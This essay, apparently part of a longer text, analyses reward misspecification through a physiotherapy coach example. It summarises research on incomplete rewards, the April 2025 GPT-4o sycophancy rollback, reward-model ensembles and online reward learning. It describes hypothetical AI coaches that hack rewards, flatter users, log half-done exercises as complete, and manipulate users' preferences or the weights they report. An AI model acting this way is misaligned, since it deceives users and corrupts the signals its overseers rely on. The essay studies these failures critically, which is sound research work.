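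A remainder that varies is also harmless if it follows the channels. Suppose a patient learns to exercise alone by exercising, so that his independence is always 0.6 times the exercise score. If his own weights are 0.3 on comfort, 0.3 on exercises and 0.4 on independence, the true value is

0.3·comfort + 0.3·exercises + 0.4·0.6·exercises = 0.3·comfort + 0.54·exercises

A reward with weights of 0.3 and 0.54 then matches the true value exactly, although no channel measures independence. A program that fitted weights to this patient's choices would find that ratio even if nobody knew why exercise mattered so much to him.

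The match has to hold for every policy that training might find, including those nobody has seen. Suppose training produces a fourth behaviour, Prompt, in which the coach counts every repetition aloud and corrects each movement as it happens. The patient completes all his exercises in slightly more comfort than under Push, but he never has to remember anything, so he learns nothing he can use at home.

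| Behaviour | Comfort | Exercises | Independence | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Soothe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Pace | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Prompt | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Moving from Push to Prompt raises the reward by 0.06 and lowers the true value by 0.18. This is reward hacking, even though both channels are accurate and the weights were exactly right for the first three behaviours.

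No positive weights can prevent this, even if they depend on context, because Prompt equals Push on exercises and beats it on comfort, so it always gets the higher reward. Meta-learning the weights would help little, even if the clinic included a test of home exercise in the outer objective, because with positive weights the coach still learns either Prompt or Soothe, which are about equally bad. Only a negative weight on comfort would make the coach prefer Push, and that would reward it for causing discomfort.

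### What happens to attributes the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a general model to ask when an incomplete reward does harm. In the model, L numbers called attributes describe the state of the world, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint prevents the attributes from all being high at once. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the reward is as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising the reward if it has no maximum.

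By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state under such a reward, every attribute the reward leaves out ends at its lower bound. If one of them were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher.

The theorem covers every continuous reward that rises with each attribute it includes. Any weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, and so do the soft-maximin rules. The plain minimum doesn't, because raising only the better score leaves the minimum unchanged. The same reasoning still applies, though, since the robot can spread the freed resources over all the included attributes.

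Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited user attention and screen space. In this simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when any other pair of attributes is rewarded.

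A version with a lower bound of 0 on every attribute is easy to work through by hand. The best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), which has a utility of 20. Suppose the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 80, so some resources are unused, and the utility is 16. With weights of w on revenue and 1 − w on engagement quality, the system ends with

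revenue = 10·w/√(w² + (1 − w)²)

engagement quality = 10·(1 − w)/√(w² + (1 − w)²)

and nothing on the other two attributes.

| Weight on revenue | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 13.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |

Equal weights on two attributes are the best choice, but they still leave people worse off than if the designers had never switched the system on. Adding a third attribute raises utility more than any change to the weights. With equal weights on three attributes, each ends at 5.8 and the utility is 17.3, which is above the starting point.

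The order of events matters too. If revenue and engagement quality rise together, the system can first use the spare resources to reach (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6), with a utility of 19.5. It then takes equally from diversity and well-being, passing through the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5). Utility drops below 16 only after revenue and engagement quality exceed 7. The reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the two measured attributes would have no reason to stop at the best state.

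### How bad it can get

In this version no attribute can fall below 0, which limits the damage. Theorem 1 doesn't by itself imply harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute's minimum may be acceptable. If the system had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12, optimising revenue and engagement with equal weights would have raised utility.

Theorem 2 identifies when the harm has no limit. Optimising the reward will push utility down to any given level, however low, if an attribute outside the reward has a low enough lower bound. This holds for every incomplete reward exactly when, for every utility level, the feasible states above that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

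The proof considers all feasible states that are at least as good as the chosen level. By compactness, one of these states has the highest reward among them. If the attributes outside the reward can fall further from there, the robot can lower one slightly to raise an attribute inside the reward, and so increase the reward. The reward's maximum must therefore lie among the states below the chosen level.

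Under a different resource constraint, the loss can far exceed the gain. Suppose an attribute with value s uses e^s units of resources, and four attributes share four units. Utility is highest, at 0, when all four attributes are 0. If the reward covers only two attributes, each of those can rise to about 0.7, for a total gain of 1.4, while the other two fall to their lower bounds. The final utility is about −18.6 if those bounds are −10, and about −198.6 if they are −100. Lowering an attribute that is already very low frees almost no resources, but the robot does it anyway because even a tiny increase in the others raises its reward.

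Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the set is compact. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it gains per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

where U is utility and C measures resource use. It is enough that each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases and eventually approaches zero, that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount. Diminishing returns are common, so the first of these conditions is plausible for many goals.

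In practice, the most important assumption is that the robot optimises the reward completely. If a language model is trained for a few hundred steps, training may stop while the reward and the true value are both still rising. The lower bounds also differ between cases. A patient who learns nothing about home exercise is no worse off in that respect than before he met the coach, but an unmeasured risk of injury could leave him far worse off.

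### Replacing the objectives as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every attribute outside the reward exactly as it was. Any gain in reward then also raises utility. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the recommender can raise revenue and engagement quality only to 3.7 each, and the utility is 19.5. However, the robot must avoid disturbing things nobody has listed, which they expect to remain hard.

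The other remedy provides the strongest theoretical case for adapting a reward. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and either switches the robot off or gives it a new reward, which may change both the attributes covered and their weights.

This isn't enough, because the robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue before the person looks. The only way to guarantee against a loss would then be to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute outside the reward only when this lets it raise one inside it.

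Theorem 3 gives a rule for which attributes to include. If the person picks those with the highest sensitivities in the current state, and values them according to their contribution to utility in that state, then any small change an efficient robot makes that raises the reward also raises utility. The robot moves resources from attributes where they bring less utility to attributes where they bring more.

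In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality have sensitivities of 0.25, while diversity and well-being have sensitivities of 0.083. The right reward for the first period therefore covers revenue and engagement quality. This is the same pair that led to a utility of 14.1 when the reward never changed. Suppose the state at the next review is (4.5, 5.4, 5.5, 4.5), with a utility of 19.9. Revenue and well-being now have the highest sensitivities, so the person should replace engagement quality with well-being in the reward.

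The person can repeat this to get steady improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews. If the robot reached (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) before the first review, the harm would already have happened. When the reward can include only two attributes, improvement is guaranteed only until the three highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen before the world reaches its best state.

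Combining the two remedies does reach it. At each step the reward covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot does not change the others. In the table, the robot fully optimises each reward before the person replaces it.

| Attributes in the reward | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16.00 |
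| Revenue, diversity | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality, well-being | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.90 |
| Revenue, engagement quality | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.95 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.00 |

Every reward in the table weights its two attributes equally, so the improvement comes entirely from changing which attributes the reward includes. Someone who could adjust only the weights on revenue and engagement quality would end with at most 14.1, unless they switched the system off in time.

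The theorem makes the strong assumption that the person can tell how much each attribute matters in the current state, including well-being, which the designers left out because they could hardly measure it. A rough judgment may be enough, since choosing the attributes requires only ranking them by how much they matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality, uncertain preferences and disagreements between people to future work. They also require that the robot not hinder the person's revisions, a condition that can fail if the system influences the person who makes them.

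### Signs that an objective is missing

A clinic can't add an independence channel until somebody notices that independence matters, but patients' choices can provide a clue. Suppose a patient compares Push with Prompt 100 times and picks Push 80 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model with positive weights, he should pick Push less than half the time, because Prompt is at least as good on both channels. Either he cares about something the channels omit or one of the channels is inaccurate. If the clinic only refitted the weights, it could miss this problem, because the fit would make comfort's weight negative or zero.

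Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a similar check into a robot arm that learns when people push it. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's distance from the table. A woman who pushes the arm away from her body may also move it closer to the table. A robot with no feature for its distance from people would infer that she wants it near the table.

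To avoid this mistake, the program compares her push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

confidence = k / (2·(effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

Effort is the squared size of the forces on the joints, and k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a person pushes such an arm with an effort of 10. If the gentlest push that would have brought the arm equally close to the table had an effort of 9.5, the confidence is 7. If an effort of 3 would have been enough, the confidence is 0.5, and the person probably wanted something else. The program converts the confidence into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, and changes the weights less when that probability is low.

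Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people and tested the formula with different features removed from the robot's model. Confidence was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. In a second study, 12 people taught the robot four tasks, two of which involved a missing feature. The confidence check brought the robot's final path significantly closer to the desired one on those two tasks and made no significant difference on the other two.

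Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't find that the robot completed or understood the tasks better. The check stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't identify the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot should ideally do that too, which is hard from a single push.

The method can give high confidence in the wrong objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports a case in which people demonstrated whole movements. When participants kept a cup of coffee away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of 12 demonstrations gave high confidence. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low. But from a different starting position, some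 movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was what mattered.

The coach would have the same difficulty before it discovered Prompt. As long as independence rises and falls with exercises, a reward without independence explains the patient's choices perfectly. Evidence of the missing objective appears only when the two stop moving together, so a clinic that wants to find out early should deliberately show patients sessions in which one changes without the other. In the robot study, the confidence was lower when the program used all 12 demonstrations together, because people had ignored the laptop in some of them.

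The robot can also treat an objective as missing when it already has a feature for it. It had a feature for distance from the table, for which the ideal movement was to drop to the table at once and stay there. People lowered the arm gradually instead, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained, and the robot needed several to recognise what people wanted. Bobu and colleagues add that a richer set of features makes a missing objective harder to detect, because some combination of them can usually explain any one input.

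### Asking about neglected features

Sometimes the model includes a feature that people's teaching has barely covered. Someone demonstrating how to carry a knife across a kitchen may carefully avoid the stove but pay less attention to how close the blade comes to other people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from an earlier method that sorts features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. That method detects neglect from how the features vary across demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant features.

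The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Next it asks people to compare pairs of movements, choosing the pairs to reduce its uncertainty, much as MORAL does. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the questions are too. The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about.

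In simulations with ten initial demonstrations, this improved the learned reward's performance over standard questioning by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, discarding the bad estimates and explaining the questions each improved the result significantly, and the two together helped more than their separate effects combined. But the researchers told the program which features were neglected, so the human study didn't test the detection step. In the simulations, misclassifying a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot's initial reward worse.

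The explanations also had a drawback. When only one feature was neglected, performance in the simulations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because people who attend to a single feature reveal nothing about how to trade it off against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance all the features.

This method would help a coach that had a reward channel for independence but little evidence about how much weight to give it. It chooses among features that someone has already listed, so it couldn't discover independence if nobody had thought of it.

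### When a wrong set of features does little harm

Some systems tolerate errors in their features well. Kusaka and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with eight zones, where one agent, the leader, set the insulation and airflow and another, the follower, ran the heating and cooling. The leader didn't know the follower's reward, so it inferred one from the follower's behaviour, as a weighted sum of features, and used it to predict how the follower would respond to changes in the building.

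They then made the features wrong in several ways. The leader's return is negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Features the leader used | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| No terms for interactions between zones | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three features fixed at wrong weights | −129.9 |
| Two irrelevant features added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant features added | −130.9 |
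| The three heaviest features fixed at their true weights | −141.4 |
| No account of the follower's response | −153.2 |

Leaving out the interaction terms did not visibly reduce performance. Setting three weights to 1, 1 and 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8 also had almost no effect. The follower's behaviour provided the least evidence about those features, and the method already ignores directions in which the evidence is weak. Fixing three weights at their correct values reduced performance the most, as it stopped the method from adjusting features that made up 80% of the total weight on temperature. In this task, being able to adjust the estimate mattered more than its accuracy. A leader given the follower's exact reward did worse, scoring −155.8 to −171.4 in the tests with interaction terms, because its gradients became unstable.

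These results come from a few runs of one simulated task, and all the errors were in the leader's model of the follower's reward. The leader's own objective was complete, and it needed that model only to predict which changes to the building would help. A clinic could likewise design a good exercise programme from a crude model of what motivates its patients, provided it measured everything it wanted the programme to achieve. If it didn't measure independence, a better model of the patients would only help it raise comfort and exercises while reducing their independence.

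## Channels and weights that the system can influence

Prompt, the coach that counts every repetition aloud, exploits a gap in the reward, but its scores are accurate. A coach that chooses its own words and keeps its own records can also inflate the scores. Suppose training finds a fifth behaviour, Flatter, in which the coach charms the patient into giving top ratings and logs half-done exercises as complete. The software records 1.0 on both channels, although the patient's real comfort is 0.4 and he has done half his exercises.

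| Behaviour | Measured comfort, exercises | Reward at w = 0.6 | Minimum | Real comfort, exercises | True value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Soothe | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Pace | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Flatter | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.44 |

Flatter's reward is w + (1 − w) = 1 at every weight, and every other behaviour earns less than 1 when both weights are positive. Any pair of positive weights therefore selects Flatter, as does the minimum rule. Flatter also opens any gate and satisfies any limit on comfort. Under a rule that follows training progress, such as AMRP, neither channel would appear to lag. Yet Flatter is worse than Pace on both true objectives, so no patient who values both would choose it.

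Under GRPO, if the coach tries these four behaviours once each at a comfort weight of 0.6, Flatter's advantage is +1.64. Soothe's advantage, which was +1.39 before Flatter appeared, falls to −0.04. As with Prompt, only a negative weight could make another behaviour win.

Weights have more influence if the coach can inflate only one channel. Suppose a motion sensor counts the exercises, so Flatter's measured scores are (1.0, 0.5) and its reward is 0.5 + 0.5w, where w is the comfort weight. Flatter still beats Soothe at every w below 1, but Push beats Flatter when w is below about 0.385. For a patient whose comfort weight is 0.6, lowering the coach's weight that far raises the true value from 0.44 to 0.52, though Soothe would give him 0.68. The minimum rule would now select Pace, with a true value of 0.55. Better weights or a different rule can limit the damage from an inflated channel if another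 channel stays accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

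OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post-mortem gives neither the weights nor separate results for each change, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

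If this assessment is right, the weights were part of the problem. The thumbs ratings are like the coach's comfort ratings, and the primary signal is like the motion sensor. A smaller weight on the ratings, or a larger one on the primary signal, might have kept the model close to its earlier behaviour, but OpenAI would first have had to notice that the balance was wrong. No choice of weights could show whether a thumbs-up was for an answer that helped the user or one that merely pleased them.

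OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

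The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it also measured thumbs ratings. A model that learns to win approval will tend to do well on both the reward and the test. If OpenAI had meta-learned the weights with the test results as the outer objective, it might have given the ratings even more weight. The testers' unease was useful because it came from a different kind of evidence.

### What changed afterwards

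In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. One compliment is unlikely to inflate satisfaction measured over months, but months of conversation also give a chatbot more opportunity to change what satisfies its users.

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, more attention to expert testers, and a review process in which problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results looked good. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI then changed the reward itself. It scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, and made that score a reward signal in training. This gave sycophancy its own channel, whereas the earlier reward had controlled it only indirectly.

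On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader scored the tests and supplied the training reward. If so, training could have favored forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect, and the test would have missed them too.

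OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an October 2025 update cut responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two outside studies. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

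Sycophancy extends beyond any one company or update. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, for a study published in *Science* in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be wrong.

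In the study's experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic interaction reduced their willingness to apologise or repair a relationship by up to 28%, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. A co-author told reporters that making the tone more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference (WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026). This preference is worse for a reward based on ratings than random error, because more ratings would average out random errors but would only measure the preference for flattery more precisely. Fitting separate weights to each user's choices could give the most flattery to the people who like it most.

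### Combining several imperfect judges

Because a system can exploit the errors of a single reward model, a designer might combine the scores of several in an ensemble. The models are often trained on the same human comparisons from different random starting points. The ensemble can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

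For example, suppose four reward models each give an honest session 0.60 and give Flatter 0.80, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92. Flatter beats the honest session on both its average (0.86) and its lowest score (0.80). Its scores vary little, so a moderate penalty for disagreement wouldn't change the result either. If a fifth model detected the flattery and gave Flatter 0.40, taking the lowest score would reject Flatter, but its average, 0.77, would still be higher than the honest session's.

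In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared ensembles of four reward models with a single reward model containing eight sub-networks, called experts. They trained this model and merged its experts into one network, with learned weights for seven of them. Then they trained a small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on each reward and scored its answers with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

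With an ordinary reward model, the reward tended to rise throughout training, while the gold score rose early and then collapsed. The merged models generally had higher gold scores than the ensembles when training had activated four or six experts at a time, but their scores also peaked and then declined. The result depended on the fixed weight of the eighth expert, which was always active. At a weight of 0.1, the reward rose late in training while the gold score fell, and at 0.9 the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tested.

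Even the best merged model picked the answer people preferred in only 58–61% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Fu and Xue warn that ensembles can remain vulnerable when their members share biases, but their experiments don't measure how often this happens. The gold model can't be used to measure this reliably, because it was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it evaluated and may share their biases.

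Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that reweighting cannot fundamentally prevent reward hacking in image generators. The highest reward that a good image can earn differs between prompts, but training usually minimises

C − (w1·R1 + … + wK·RK)

with one constant, C, for every prompt. They blame the constant for pushing some images beyond what is realistically possible. In this formula, however, C has no effect on the gradient, so a separate constant for each prompt would leave training unchanged. The more convincing part of the argument is that the formula keeps rewarding higher scores after an image has stopped getting better.

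The paper's second explanation concerns weak reward models. CLIP, which scores how well an image fits its description, matched human preferences 60% of the time, while another model, HP, matched them 88% of the time. Training an image generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered its HP score by 4.4%.

Ba and colleagues therefore use a program based on GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse in the images. If it finds any, it removes the weak reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. They also replace the single target with the best combinations of scores found for each prompt. People preferred the results nearly 80% of the time, although only 17% of the images improved on all four rewards.

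Removing a reward model is the same as setting its weight to zero, so this is an adaptive weight. It can respond to reward hacking because the program examines the images as well as their scores. The program also restores an earlier model, whereas the Lagrange multiplier in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment reached zero after the damage and did not undo it. The coach would need similar outside evidence, such as a physiotherapist's observations of some sessions.

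### When a means becomes the end

A reward can also fail by giving credit for something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent trying to leave it succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step. The agent then reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state.

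Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on waits for an average of 100 steps, and spends one more step at the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns (100 − 1)/102 = 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Under the worst policy, the agent goes to the intermediate state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the agent also receives a reward of M/20, or 5, for being at the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle averages (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 per step. The policy that maximizes this reward is therefore to stay and never reach the goal, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Any intermediate reward above about 0.99 has this effect, even though reaching the goal earns 100.

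A reward for an intermediate step can have a large effect despite its small weight if the agent can collect it repeatedly. For example, if a clinic gives its coach a small reward for each session a patient attends, as a step towards recovery, the coach may keep patients coming back instead of making them well enough to leave. If the clinic rewarded attendance only after the patient recovered, the coach would gain nothing from treatment that never ended.

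Learning the reward from people's choices can introduce the same error. A patient may choose an exercise he dislikes because he expects it to help his shoulder later. Standard methods assume that he judges only what happens in the sessions he compares, but he may also count the future rewards he expects. Marklund and colleagues prove that if he does, and he compares single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward of each state equals its expected future value plus a constant.

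In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on this learned reward stays at the intermediate state whenever M is above about 1.01. The proofs of severe harm cover only that example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar harm elsewhere when the agent can't reach the goal often but can remain at the means, and when the means brings much less than the average reward.

### Influencing what the system learns

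If a program keeps learning the weights from users' answers during use, the system can also increase its reward by influencing those answers. Suppose the coach can't falsify its scores and has only Push, Soothe and Pace. Its maximum reward is 0.60 with a comfort weight of 0.5, and 0.92 with a weight of 0.9, because it then hardly needs to satisfy the second objective. If the patient says 0.5 when he is rested and 0.9 when he is exhausted, the coach can get more reward by tiring him out before it asks. Context-dependent weights create a similar opportunity if the context includes the coach's own words.

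Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that rule out such behaviour to different degrees. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward it will learn. In symbols,

sum over all histories of P(history | policy)·(expected reward function learned from that history)

must be the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

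The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for success as a doctor.

- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. It would ask the mother even if doing so cost 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.
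- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the average is the same whomever the child asks. The process is unriggable, but the child still influences which answer it gets.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

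Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent maximises the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their envelope example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

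They tested this in a small grid, where an agent could walk to a parent for advice and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as the correct one. The table gives the expected reward of the best policy for each learner, judged by her answer.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
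|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either answer equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer but wastes steps asking her. In the second, it does not ask. While its goal is unsettled, the money counts for half of the banker's reward, so its expected reward from going straight to the money is 4.9. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although his answer is wrong half the time.

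The counterfactual remedy requires the agent to work out what people would have said, and designers must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. That includes the periodic human revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

In a simple version, the clinic could have a physiotherapist ask about the patient's priorities before the coach meets him, then keep the weights fixed. The coach can't affect his answers, but it also can't respond if his priorities change during treatment.

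### Influencing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person's reward function as dependent on their preferences, beliefs and emotions, all of which the system's actions can change. The value of an action can then depend on which version of the person judges it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the objective is *real-time reward*, which values each step by Bob's preferences at that step, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9·100 = 800. If the system plans for more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly use this objective,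 since each click reflects the user's state at the time.

The *initial reward* alternative scores everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. The system would then not try to change them. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot with this objective might encourage a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them at first, even if he would later have questioned them.

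The coach faces the same choice. Suppose a patient starts with a comfort weight of 0.4. The coach could spend one session persuading him that exercise hardly matters, which would raise his comfort weight to 0.9. That session would score 0.3 on both channels. The table compares two plans over 40 sessions.

| Plan | Total by his weights at the time | Total by his initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Push in every session | 27.2 | 27.2 |
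| Persuade him, then soothe | 36.2 | 20.6 |

Real-time reward favours persuasion, and initial reward favours pushing. Persuasion increases the coach's total reward only if the coach counts at least three sessions, so a shorter planning horizon would prevent it. But a coach that counts only two sessions would also ignore benefits that take weeks to appear, which are the purpose of physiotherapy. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, real-time reward creates incentives to influence people when the horizon is long enough, and that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence them.

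Now suppose a frightened patient starts with a comfort weight of 0.6, and the coach persuades him that recovery is worth some discomfort. The comfort weight falls to 0.1, and the coach pushes him from then on. The totals for this approach and for soothing him throughout are the same as in the table, yet many people would call the coach's approach good physiotherapy. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to decide which preferences should count.

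Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each one either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings only inaction counts as optimal. A coach that cautious could not encourage a reluctant patient or reassure a frightened one. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.
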